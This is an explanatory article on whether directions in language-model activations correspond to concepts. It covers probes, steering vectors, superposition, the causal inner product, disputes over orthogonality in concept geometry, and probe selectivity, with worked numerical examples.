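# Do directions inside language models correspond to specific concepts?

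## What it means for a direction to stand for a concept

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Training, the automatic adjustment of the program on a large body of text, determines what those numbers mean. Because no programmer chooses the meanings, interpretability researchers try to work them out afterwards. One of their most common working assumptions is that a concept such as negative sentiment, the French language or the Golden Gate Bridge corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. If so, a researcher can detect the concept by measuring how far the numbers lie along the direction, and can change what the model writes by pushing them further along it.

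This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the now usual picture of this process, in which each token position carries one running vector, called the residual stream, through all the layers. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back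 in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In a large model it has thousands of entries.

The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at the word "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. Each neuron therefore has its own direction,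 which makes neurons an obvious place to look for concepts.

### A direction in three dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations has only three numbers, and the activation for some token at some layer is h = (3, 1, 2). Suppose a researcher proposes d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the direction for negative sentiment. The length of d is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

To read the direction, the researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. This number is the projection of h on d. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, computes a number like this and compares it with a threshold.

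To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of d to h while the model is running. Adding 5d, which is (3, 4, 0), gives (6, 5, 2) and raises the projection by 5, from 2.6 to 7.6. To ablate the direction, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along d, which is 2.6d, or (1.56, 2.08, 0). This leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has a projection of 0.

Now let a second concept, French, have the direction (1, 0, 0). The two directions are not at right angles, so every operation on one disturbs the other:

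| Operation | Activation | Projection on d (sentiment) | Projection on (1, 0, 0) (French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Add 5d | (6, 5, 2) | 7.6 | 6 |
| Ablate d | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 | 1.44 |

This arithmetic holds for any d, including one drawn at random. Only experiments on the model can show whether 2.6 has anything to do with sentiment and whether later layers respond to it.

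### Word analogies

The idea that directions represent meaning is older than the transformer. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the word vectors inside a recurrent network, an earlier design of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. "Apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very near "queen".

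They tested this observation with 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?" The method subtracts the vector for the first word from the vector for the second, adds the vector for the third, and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. With the largest vectors, it answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, whereas guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy was much higher for verbs (62.2%) than for adjectives (23.9%).

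Later word vectors scored far higher, but scores fell again on a harder test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on one analogy test and fell below 30% on a larger one. The larger test comes from Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, and has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Their own comparison is cleaner because it uses the same vectors for both tests. A GloVe model they trained scored 80.4% on the older test, which Google researchers had built, and 28.5% on the new one.

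Much of the gap comes from the choice of relations. In the older test, more than half of the questions about meaning concern one relation, between a capital and its country. Gladkova and colleagues also report results for each relation from a second model, which they built from counts of how often words occur together. In one typical setting, it scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals, 25% on male and female pairs (the relation in the king and queen example), and 0% on animals and their shelters (such as fox and den). They point out that a low score may mean either that the vectors don't hold the relation or that they hold it in a form that one constant offset cannot retrieve.

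Additive analogies also appear in newer networks, under stricter scoring. The usual scoring excludes the three words in the question as possible answers, which makes the task easier. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) kept the inputs as candidates. The analogies were correct 99.2% of the time for small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They also changed only the subject in sentences like "the actor will see the chef". In ModernBERT, a recent transformer that produces sentence vectors, making the same change in different sentences shifted their vectors in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 means identical directions, 0 means right angles).

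### Features, neurons and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extended the observation to neural networks in general, describing them as having "features of the input represented as directions in activation space". The paper split this idea into two properties. Decomposability means an activation breaks up into features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means each feature has its own direction, so an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present.

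Only this last step has to be linear. A feature can depend on the text in a complicated way, but the hypothesis rules out a complicated code for storing the result. Its proponents expect a simple code because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Later researchers have tried to turn this intuition into proofs.

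"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. It rejects defining a feature as any property a human can understand, because a network such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold might rely on a chemical structure that no one has named yet. A feature is therefore a unit the model itself is supposed to represent, and it may or may not match a concept, which is something a person can name.

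In language models, single neurons seldom match a single concept cleanly. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". Elhage and colleagues explain polysemanticity by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

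"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated, in networks small enough to draw, that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. One network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

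When five features are represented by the directions of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature present at strength 1 therefore also produces a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two directions further away. A ReLU with a suitable threshold removes these false readings. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at strength 1, the absent feature reads 0.62 and each of the two present features reads only 0.19. This arrangement works as long as such pairs rarely occur together.

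In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features as directions at 45 degrees to both neurons, so each neuron responds to both features. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-size models.

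### What exactly the hypothesis claims

The claim that "features are directions" doesn't specify how many features are directions. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to single directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because confirmed examples, however many, provide little evidence about the features nobody has examined.

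Lee and colleagues restate the strong form as a claim about all features, where Smith had written "vast majority". A single exception is enough to refute a claim about all features, and they consider it refuted by cases that include circular codes for the days of the week. Smith's wording allows for a handful of exceptions. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature found to be nonlinear was not one of the "some".

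The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, revisited the definition of the word and found that it had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept the mathematical sense and gave it two conditions. The first is that features combine by addition, so a text that is both French and negative has an activation containing the sum of the vectors for those two features. The second is that a feature's intensity determines the length of its vector, so a more strongly negative text has a longer sentiment vector pointing the same way.

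A feature can meet both conditions without occupying a single direction. It could fill a plane, where the angle gives its value and the distance from the centre gives its strength. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but would have to start over if the two conditions failed. These features do make it harder to match a concept to a direction, because each value still has a direction, but there are infinitely many of them and none is privileged.

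Adding vectors also loses order, as Zhang and McCoy illustrate with the sequence 2, 1, 7. If a network represented the sequence as the sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7, it would represent 2, 7, 1 the same way. One fix is to treat "7 in third place" as its own feature, which takes 120 vectors for 20 possible numbers and six places. Zhang and McCoy think language would need far too many vectors, one for every word in every grammatical slot, so they propose that networks instead combine a vector for the item with a vector for its role. Whether a representation is a plain sum therefore depends partly on what counts as one feature.

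### A version that evidence could refute

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A testable claim has to specify the model, the place in the model (usually a layer), the feature, and the dataset. The dataset matters because results can vary widely between datasets. The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on one set of questions and 28.5% on another. To show that the choice of feature matters, Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, so an experimenter who had tried only these probes would have reported that the model did not represent the board linearly. But probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached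 99%.

The same problem can be harder to notice when a concept has a familiar name. One study of "gender" looks at pairs like king and queen, and another looks at sentences about nurses, so a positive result in the first is not evidence of one in the second.

The claim must also be about either how the model turns text into an activation (formation) or how it turns the activation into output (use). For formation, Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented if, for some matrix W and offset b, the prediction W·h + b from the activation h has an average error on the chosen dataset below a tolerance fixed in advance. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's behaviour. Probes test formation and interventions test use, so a good probe result does not establish that the model uses the representation.

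This precision makes each result narrow. A finding about layer 15 of one model does not carry over to layer 20, or to next year's model. That narrowness seems justified, given how the analogy results behaved. The definition of use is less strict, because it lets the experimenter choose the intervention, and adding a vector qualifies. But adding 5d in the example above moved the activation to (6, 5, 2), which ordinary text may never produce. The model's response to that activation need not show how it handles ordinary text.

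Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. In the displacement version, a feature is an offset between activations, such as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". In the decoding version, it is a rule for reading a number off an activation. In the superposition version, it is one term in a sum, and in the subspace version, it is a line, a plane or something larger. A computer stores both offsets and reading rules as lists of numbers the same length as the activation, so researchers routinely compare them or use one in place of the other.

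In the three-number example, suppose someone rewrites the model to double the first number in every activation and halve every later weight that multiplies it. In a network with no other complications, the outputs stay exactly the same. The activation is now (6, 1, 2). The steering vector 5d has to change from (3, 4, 0) to (6, 4, 0) to keep its old effect, and the probe has to change from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.3, 0.8, 0) to keep its old reading of 2.6. The steering vector and the probe used to point in the same direction, and now they are about 36 degrees apart, even though the model's outputs haven't changed.

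Most transformers rescale the residual stream at each layer, which rules out this rewriting there. Inside attention layers, however, Yao and colleagues show that a large family of such rewritings leaves the model's function intact. The angle between a probe and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of geometry, which researchers often leave unstated. Yao and colleagues find a related slip in work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues add a vector at full length, where its size matters, but scale the same vector to unit length before ablating it, so that only its direction matters. Both interventions work, but treating both as evidence for one "refusal direction" claims more than either supports by itself.

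### Four claims

A researcher who writes that a direction "represents" a concept may mean any of four things. Each requires different evidence, and some can be true of a direction while others are false.

- The concept is readable from the direction. The projection predicts whether the concept is present, including in text that played no part in finding the direction. This is a claim about formation, and linear probes are the standard test.

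- The direction is steerable. Adding it to activations changes what the model writes in the way the concept would lead one to expect. Lee and colleagues would count this as a kind of use. It is worth keeping apart, because an added vector can have effects that the model's own activations never have.

- The model uses the direction. On ordinary text, its output depends on how far the activation lies along the direction, so that ablating the direction, or swapping in the projection from another text, changes the result accordingly. Readability does not guarantee this. If every later layer in the example took in only the third number of h, then d could predict sentiment perfectly and ablating it would change nothing.

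- The direction is specific to the concept: it means this and nothing else. The *Circuits Updates* note on measuring features defines specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present when the detector fires. It sets this against sensitivity, the likelihood that the detector fires when the concept is present, which Anthropic has found harder to measure. Specificity can fail even when everything else holds. Adding 5d in the example raised the sentiment reading from 2.6 to 7.6, and it also doubled the reading for French.

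## Mathematical arguments about linear representation

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out when a vector can change one concept without affecting others, such as French in the example above, and how that vector relates to the one a probe uses. The argument starts from pairs of words.

### Word pairs and the softmax formula

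Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. The concept male-to-female corresponds to a set of counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because they cannot vary independently.

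The paper separates three versions of the linear claim. In the subspace version, the differences within all the pairs point the same way. In the measurement version, a linear probe gives the probability of the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. It isn't obvious that the same vector could work for all three.

The link between them is the last step of the model. Let λ(x) be the last-layer activation for a text x, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of a word y, meaning the list of numbers that the output matrix holds for that word. The softmax formula then gives the probability that y comes next:

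P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is the same for every word, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the last layer. If λ(x) is (3, 1, 2) and the difference between the two unembedding vectors is (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 2.6, so "queen" is about 13 times as probable as "king".

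This is true of any two words, including "queen" and "toaster". The subspace version adds the hypothesis that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", and so on for every such pair. If so, one direction measures gender for all the pairs, up to a scale that depends on the pair. Experiments are needed to test whether the differences are parallel.

The derivation works only at the last layer, where the model computes probabilities from the activation using only a matrix and the softmax. An activation at layer 15 of a 32-layer model still passes through 17 attention and MLP layers. These are not linear, so the log ratio is no longer a simple product. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers.

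They tested the subspace version on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts, most of them from the analogy questions of Gladkova and colleagues. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the two words' vectors over all pairs but one, then projected the remaining pair's difference onto that average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, these remaining pairs lined up with the average much better than random word pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not.

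A direction built this way can avoid correlations that an ordinary trained probe would learn. If French texts were more often about men, for example, a probe trained on them could pick up that correlation, but the word pairs would not contain it. However, many concepts have no word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give truthfulness as an example. They add that one pair can fit several concepts, since "king" and "queen" are also neighbouring playing cards. Using many pairs reduces this ambiguity because others, such as "man" and "woman", differ in gender but are not playing cards.

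### The causal inner product

The direction that measures a concept is not always the right vector to add when steering. Suppose the three-number example describes a last layer, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) measuring sentiment and (1, 0, 0) measuring French. A vector that raises sentiment without affecting French must have a positive product with the first and a product of zero with the second. The vector (0, 1, 0) meets both conditions. Adding five times this vector turns (3, 1, 2) into (3, 6, 2), which raises the sentiment reading from 2.6 to 6.6 and leaves French at 3. The vector (0, 1, 7) has the same effect on both readings, so a steering vector is unique only if there are enough separable concepts to determine every dimension.

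Park and colleagues prove that the two kinds of vector can coincide under a different inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. The projections so far have used the ordinary inner product, but training gives no reason to prefer it, because the angles can change without affecting the model's probabilities. This happens when every unembedding vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix and every last-layer activation by the inverse of that matrix's transpose. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of change to rewrite the network in the previous section.

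A causal inner product is an inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. With such an inner product, one matrix converts each measuring direction into the matching steering vector. In the example, leaving out the third number, that matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). It turns the sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1.25), the clean steering direction found above. It turns the French direction (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), and adding that vector leaves sentiment unchanged because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0.

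Finding the matrix exactly would require as many separable concepts as there are dimensions, so Park and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French reveals little about whether it is feminine. Under this assumption, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors is one of the acceptable choices, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them. Using this matrix "whitens" the vocabulary, which means it rescales the space so that the word vectors spread out equally in all directions.

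The resulting steering vectors behaved as predicted. After "Long live the", the most probable next word was "king". Adding enough of the gender vector changed it to "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the gender vector left the odds of "King" versus "king" roughly constant, so it did not affect capitalisation.

This is good evidence that measurement and intervention can reflect the same structure. It is weaker evidence about how a model works, because adding a vector v at the last layer only adds v · γ(y) to the score of each word y, and no later layers process the change.

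### Why training might produce parallel differences

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to explain why the vector differences between related word pairs point in similar directions. They model language as a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender. Each complete combination of values corresponds to its own token. They use a table with one adjustable vector per context and one per token instead of a transformer, and the softmax formula combines these vectors into next-token probabilities.

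Their first explanation assumes matching odds, meaning that the odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. By the formula above, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" then have the same product with each of those context vectors, so the two differences must agree, except in components whose product with every one of those vectors is zero. The assumption holds when concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language.

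The second explanation uses gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. If the context establishes that the ruler is a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero. The softmax can only approach zero as the gap between the scores for "queen" and "king" grows without limit, so training keeps increasing the difference between their vectors. Earlier work on this kind of loss had shown that the difference ends up pointing in the direction that separates the female context from the male one by the widest margin. The same two contexts apply to "woman" and "man", so their difference ends up pointing in the same direction.

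Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss that covers one part of next-token prediction, with the context vectors held fixed. They also prove that if both kinds of vector are trained together, starting at right angles and with equal lengths, the context differences line up with the word differences. The measuring and steering directions then coincide under the ordinary inner product.

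Simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them agreed with the theory. Difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, contexts that differed in language were better aligned with the matching word direction than with most others, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that real language is more complicated and that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

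The argument does not depend on a particular architecture, so it would apply to any network with a softmax output but cannot explain anything about the layers inside a transformer. Word frequency also plays no role in it, because it describes the limit of unlimited training. In practice, frequency does seem to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that linear maps from subjects to objects tend to emerge for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

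### What next-token prediction determines

A separate line of theory asks about identifiability: does learning to predict text force a model to recover the hidden concepts behind it? Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token. They prove that the last-layer activation then has approximately this form:

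λ(x) ≈ A · [log P(c | x)] + b

The bracket is a list of the log probabilities, given the text, of all possible combinations c of concept values. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed offset, so the activation is a linear function of these log probabilities.

The proof needs several assumptions. The model must predict the true next-token probabilities exactly. The unembedding vectors must be varied enough to span the space, which they almost always are. The context and next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The tokens that the proof compares must also differ little in what they imply about the concepts, both on their own and alongside the context. Near-certainty about the concepts seems the hardest condition to meet. Liu and colleagues mention that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in the text, and the approximation is guaranteed only as such ambiguity shrinks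 towards zero.

This formula also doesn't by itself give each concept a direction. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, and the matrix A compresses the entries for all of them into a few thousand numbers, so a probe may not be able to recover each concept afterwards. Liu and colleagues derive the familiar single-concept offsets by also assuming that the context alone nearly determines every concept.

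A related theorem from 2024, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls "all-or-none", compares models that give identical next-token probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all of these models or in none. If real models meet those conditions, parallel differences are not an accident of one training run. Angles can still differ between such models, because Park and colleagues' change of geometry alters them without changing any probability.

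### How many features fit

If features are directions, an activation with a few thousand numbers has to hold a great many features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many it can hold. They separate two requirements that Elhage and colleagues had treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, as described earlier. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength to within some error ε.

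The difficulty is interference, as in the pentagon example. Its size depends on the dot products between one feature's probe vector and the representation vectors of the other active features.

LLaMA-2's activations have d = 4096 dimensions. If each feature has a random direction that also serves as its probe, the cosine between two features' directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d = 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, each adds or subtracts about 1/64 from a probe's reading. Because the signs are random, these contributions partly cancel, and the total noise is about √100/64, or 0.16. The probe therefore reads about 1 ± 0.16 when its feature is present at strength 1 and about 0 ± 0.16 when it is absent.

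A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer for any one feature more than 99.9% of the time. But with a million features, it would produce about 700 false alarms alongside the 100 features that are active. With 10 active features, the noise falls to 0.05 and false alarms practically disappear. So how many features a model can store depends heavily on how many are active at once.

Garg and colleagues require a stronger guarantee, that every combination of up to k active features be readable. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, and the interference from 100 features adds up to 100/64, or about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. To keep the error below 0.5 in every case, each cosine has to stay below 0.005. Random directions are typically that close to perpendicular only when d is about 40,000. In general, keeping the error below ε requires 1/√d to be smaller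 than ε/k, so d must exceed k²/ε².

This is why their bounds contain k². For m features and a fixed error, a dimension proportional to k² log m is enough, and a dimension proportional to (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with d, as the superposition hypothesis requires. If the decoder can be nonlinear, older results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, reduce the required dimension to about k log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features then requires roughly twice as many dimensions instead of four times as many. Adding a threshold and an activation function to the linear probe, like the ReLU in the pentagon example, does not reduce the required dimension much.

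The bounds apply to any layer. But they assume linear representation and state what it requires, so they are not evidence that a model uses it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the MLP neurons of trained models show superposition at all.

Garg and colleagues also show that features need not be perpendicular to one another. Each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can be highly correlated with one another. In the sentiment and French example, for instance, the two measuring directions are far from perpendicular, yet each concept has a clean steering vector.

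### The dispute over orthogonality

Park and colleagues found that most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and took this as a sign that the geometry reflects meaning. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog. If a perfect vector for "animal" exists, adding it should make animals more probable without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds. They proved that the difference "mammal" minus "animal" must then be perpendicular to "animal". They tested this in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, with 593 noun categories from the lexical database WordNet, and found that it held approximately.

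In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran the same code on other words. They found the same right angles for emotion categories and for nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Joy and sadness were also roughly perpendicular, although one might expect them to be opposites. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then obtained the pattern from random, untrained unembedding vectors.

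There are two reasons for this objection. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of 1/64 in LLaMA-2 and about 1/45 in Gemma 2B. Whitening then pushes the word vectors further towards right angles. The objection seems correct for the 27 concepts, because two unrelated random directions would also have a cosine near zero. The exceptions, such as the higher values among verb concepts and among language pairs, are more informative. The objection does not apply to the finding that "queen" minus "king" lines up with "woman" minus "man", because random directions in 4,096 dimensions do not line up.

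The hierarchical result needs a different explanation. If "mammal" and "animal" had unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between "mammal" minus "animal" and "animal" would be −0.71, not zero. An invented example from Golechha and colleagues shows how the cosine can be zero even when the categories are meaningless. It has six tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The first three are called "bleggs", and the first of those is also called a "lant". If the vector for each category is the average of its members' vectors, "lant" minus "blegg" is perpendicular to "blegg" because one word list contains the other (the dot product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0). Golechha and colleagues use the sum, for which this relation fails, but the average fits Park and colleagues' definition.

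One of the hierarchy paper's authors replied under the original post, agreed that the first experiments lacked baselines, and described new ones. One baseline paired each category with a random parent, and the cosines were clearly different from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast trivial, for the same reason that explains the −0.71 above. Another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning but keeps the lists nested. The right angles remained, so nesting is enough to produce them.

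The last control is the most convincing. When the researchers estimated parent and child categories from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, so the right angles depend partly on meaning. This is close to an ordinary probing result, though, in which a vector for "animal" estimated from some animal words gives about the same reading for animal words that weren't used to estimate it. Park and colleagues had also tested that directly. Held-out words gave readings near 1 on their category's vector and random words gave readings near 0, and shuffling removed the difference.

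Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the remaining structure to the statistics of text. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in writing, and the excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. For word2vec, a method that builds word vectors from such co-occurrences, they prove that this decay leads the main axes of variation to split broad branches before narrow ones, after a first component that depends mainly on how general a word is. In their example, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same pattern appears in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. On this account, the geometry is real but does not require the model to have a special mechanism for hierarchies.

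### The last-layer puzzle

The results on word pairs, training and identifiability all concern the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure earlier. The 99% accuracy in the Othello network came from the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues list similar findings for language models. Probing and steering of sentiment work best in the middle layers and decline towards the end. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for properties such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Several of the clearest nonlinear representations, including a spiral that represents numbers during addition, come from the last layer.

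Lee and colleagues call this an open problem. Existing work gives reasons why middle layers hold more useful representations in general, but not why those representations should be more linear. Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of concepts. The theory covers properties of the next word, such as whether it is "queen" rather than "king", while many experiments test properties of the text so far, such as whether a statement is true. The last layer needs to retain properties of the earlier text only as far as they affect the next word.

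Elhage and colleagues' informal argument about what a later neuron can easily read does apply to the middle layers. It gives a reason to expect linear features there, but no theorem yet uses it to predict which concepts will have them.

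## Reading concepts with linear probes, and whether the readings hold in new contexts

Researchers look for directions in a model's middle layers by experiment, usually with linear probes.

### How to fit a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* to look for a direction for truth in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They ran the model on 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. At each layer they saved the activation at the last token, the full stop, where attention can bring together information from the whole sentence. They set aside 30% of the statements for testing, subtracted the average training activation from every activation, and used logistic regression to fit a list of weights, w, on the remaining 70%.

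Logistic regression turns the product of w and the centred activation h into a probability:

p(true | h) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reading of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a reading of 2.6, as in the sentiment example, gives 0.93. For each training statement, the fitting procedure compares this probability with the label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If the probability is too low, the procedure moves w slightly in the direction of h, and if it is too high, it moves w in the opposite direction. After many steps, w separates the true statements from the false ones as well as it can. Poulis and colleagues call w the truth direction of that layer.

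Difference of means is simpler. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

d = mean of h over true statements − mean of h over false statements

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, two true statements have activations (1, 0) and (5, 4), and two false ones have (0, 0) and (4, 4). The averages are (3, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Along this direction the true statements have values 1 and 5 and the false ones 0 and 4, so no threshold separates them. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), along which both true statements have value 1 and both false ones 0 (before scaling). This direction ignores the large variation that the two groups share.

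Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. In the example, difference of means puts the true statement higher in three of the four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75, and logistic regression does so in all four, so its AUROC is 1.

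On real activations, the two directions are often close. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) fitted both to separate mathematical problems from trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.85.

### What high accuracy leaves open

A near-perfect probe score can be misleading, as in Nabi's search for a direction that separates reasoning from recall of facts. A single direction classified 99.75% of 400 prompts correctly, but a classifier that used only the words in each prompt, without any activations, reached 96%. Mathematical problems and trivia questions use different words, so the direction may mostly reflect vocabulary. In the first version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave about 96.5% accuracy. Matching the lengths reduced this to 65%, but the difference in vocabulary remained. Nabi therefore describes the direction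 as separating these two groups of tasks, not as a general axis of reasoning.

A probe can also compute a property that the model itself has not computed. If an activation preserves everything in the text, a flexible enough probe can compute any property of the text from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, called selectivity. They probed ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

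| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

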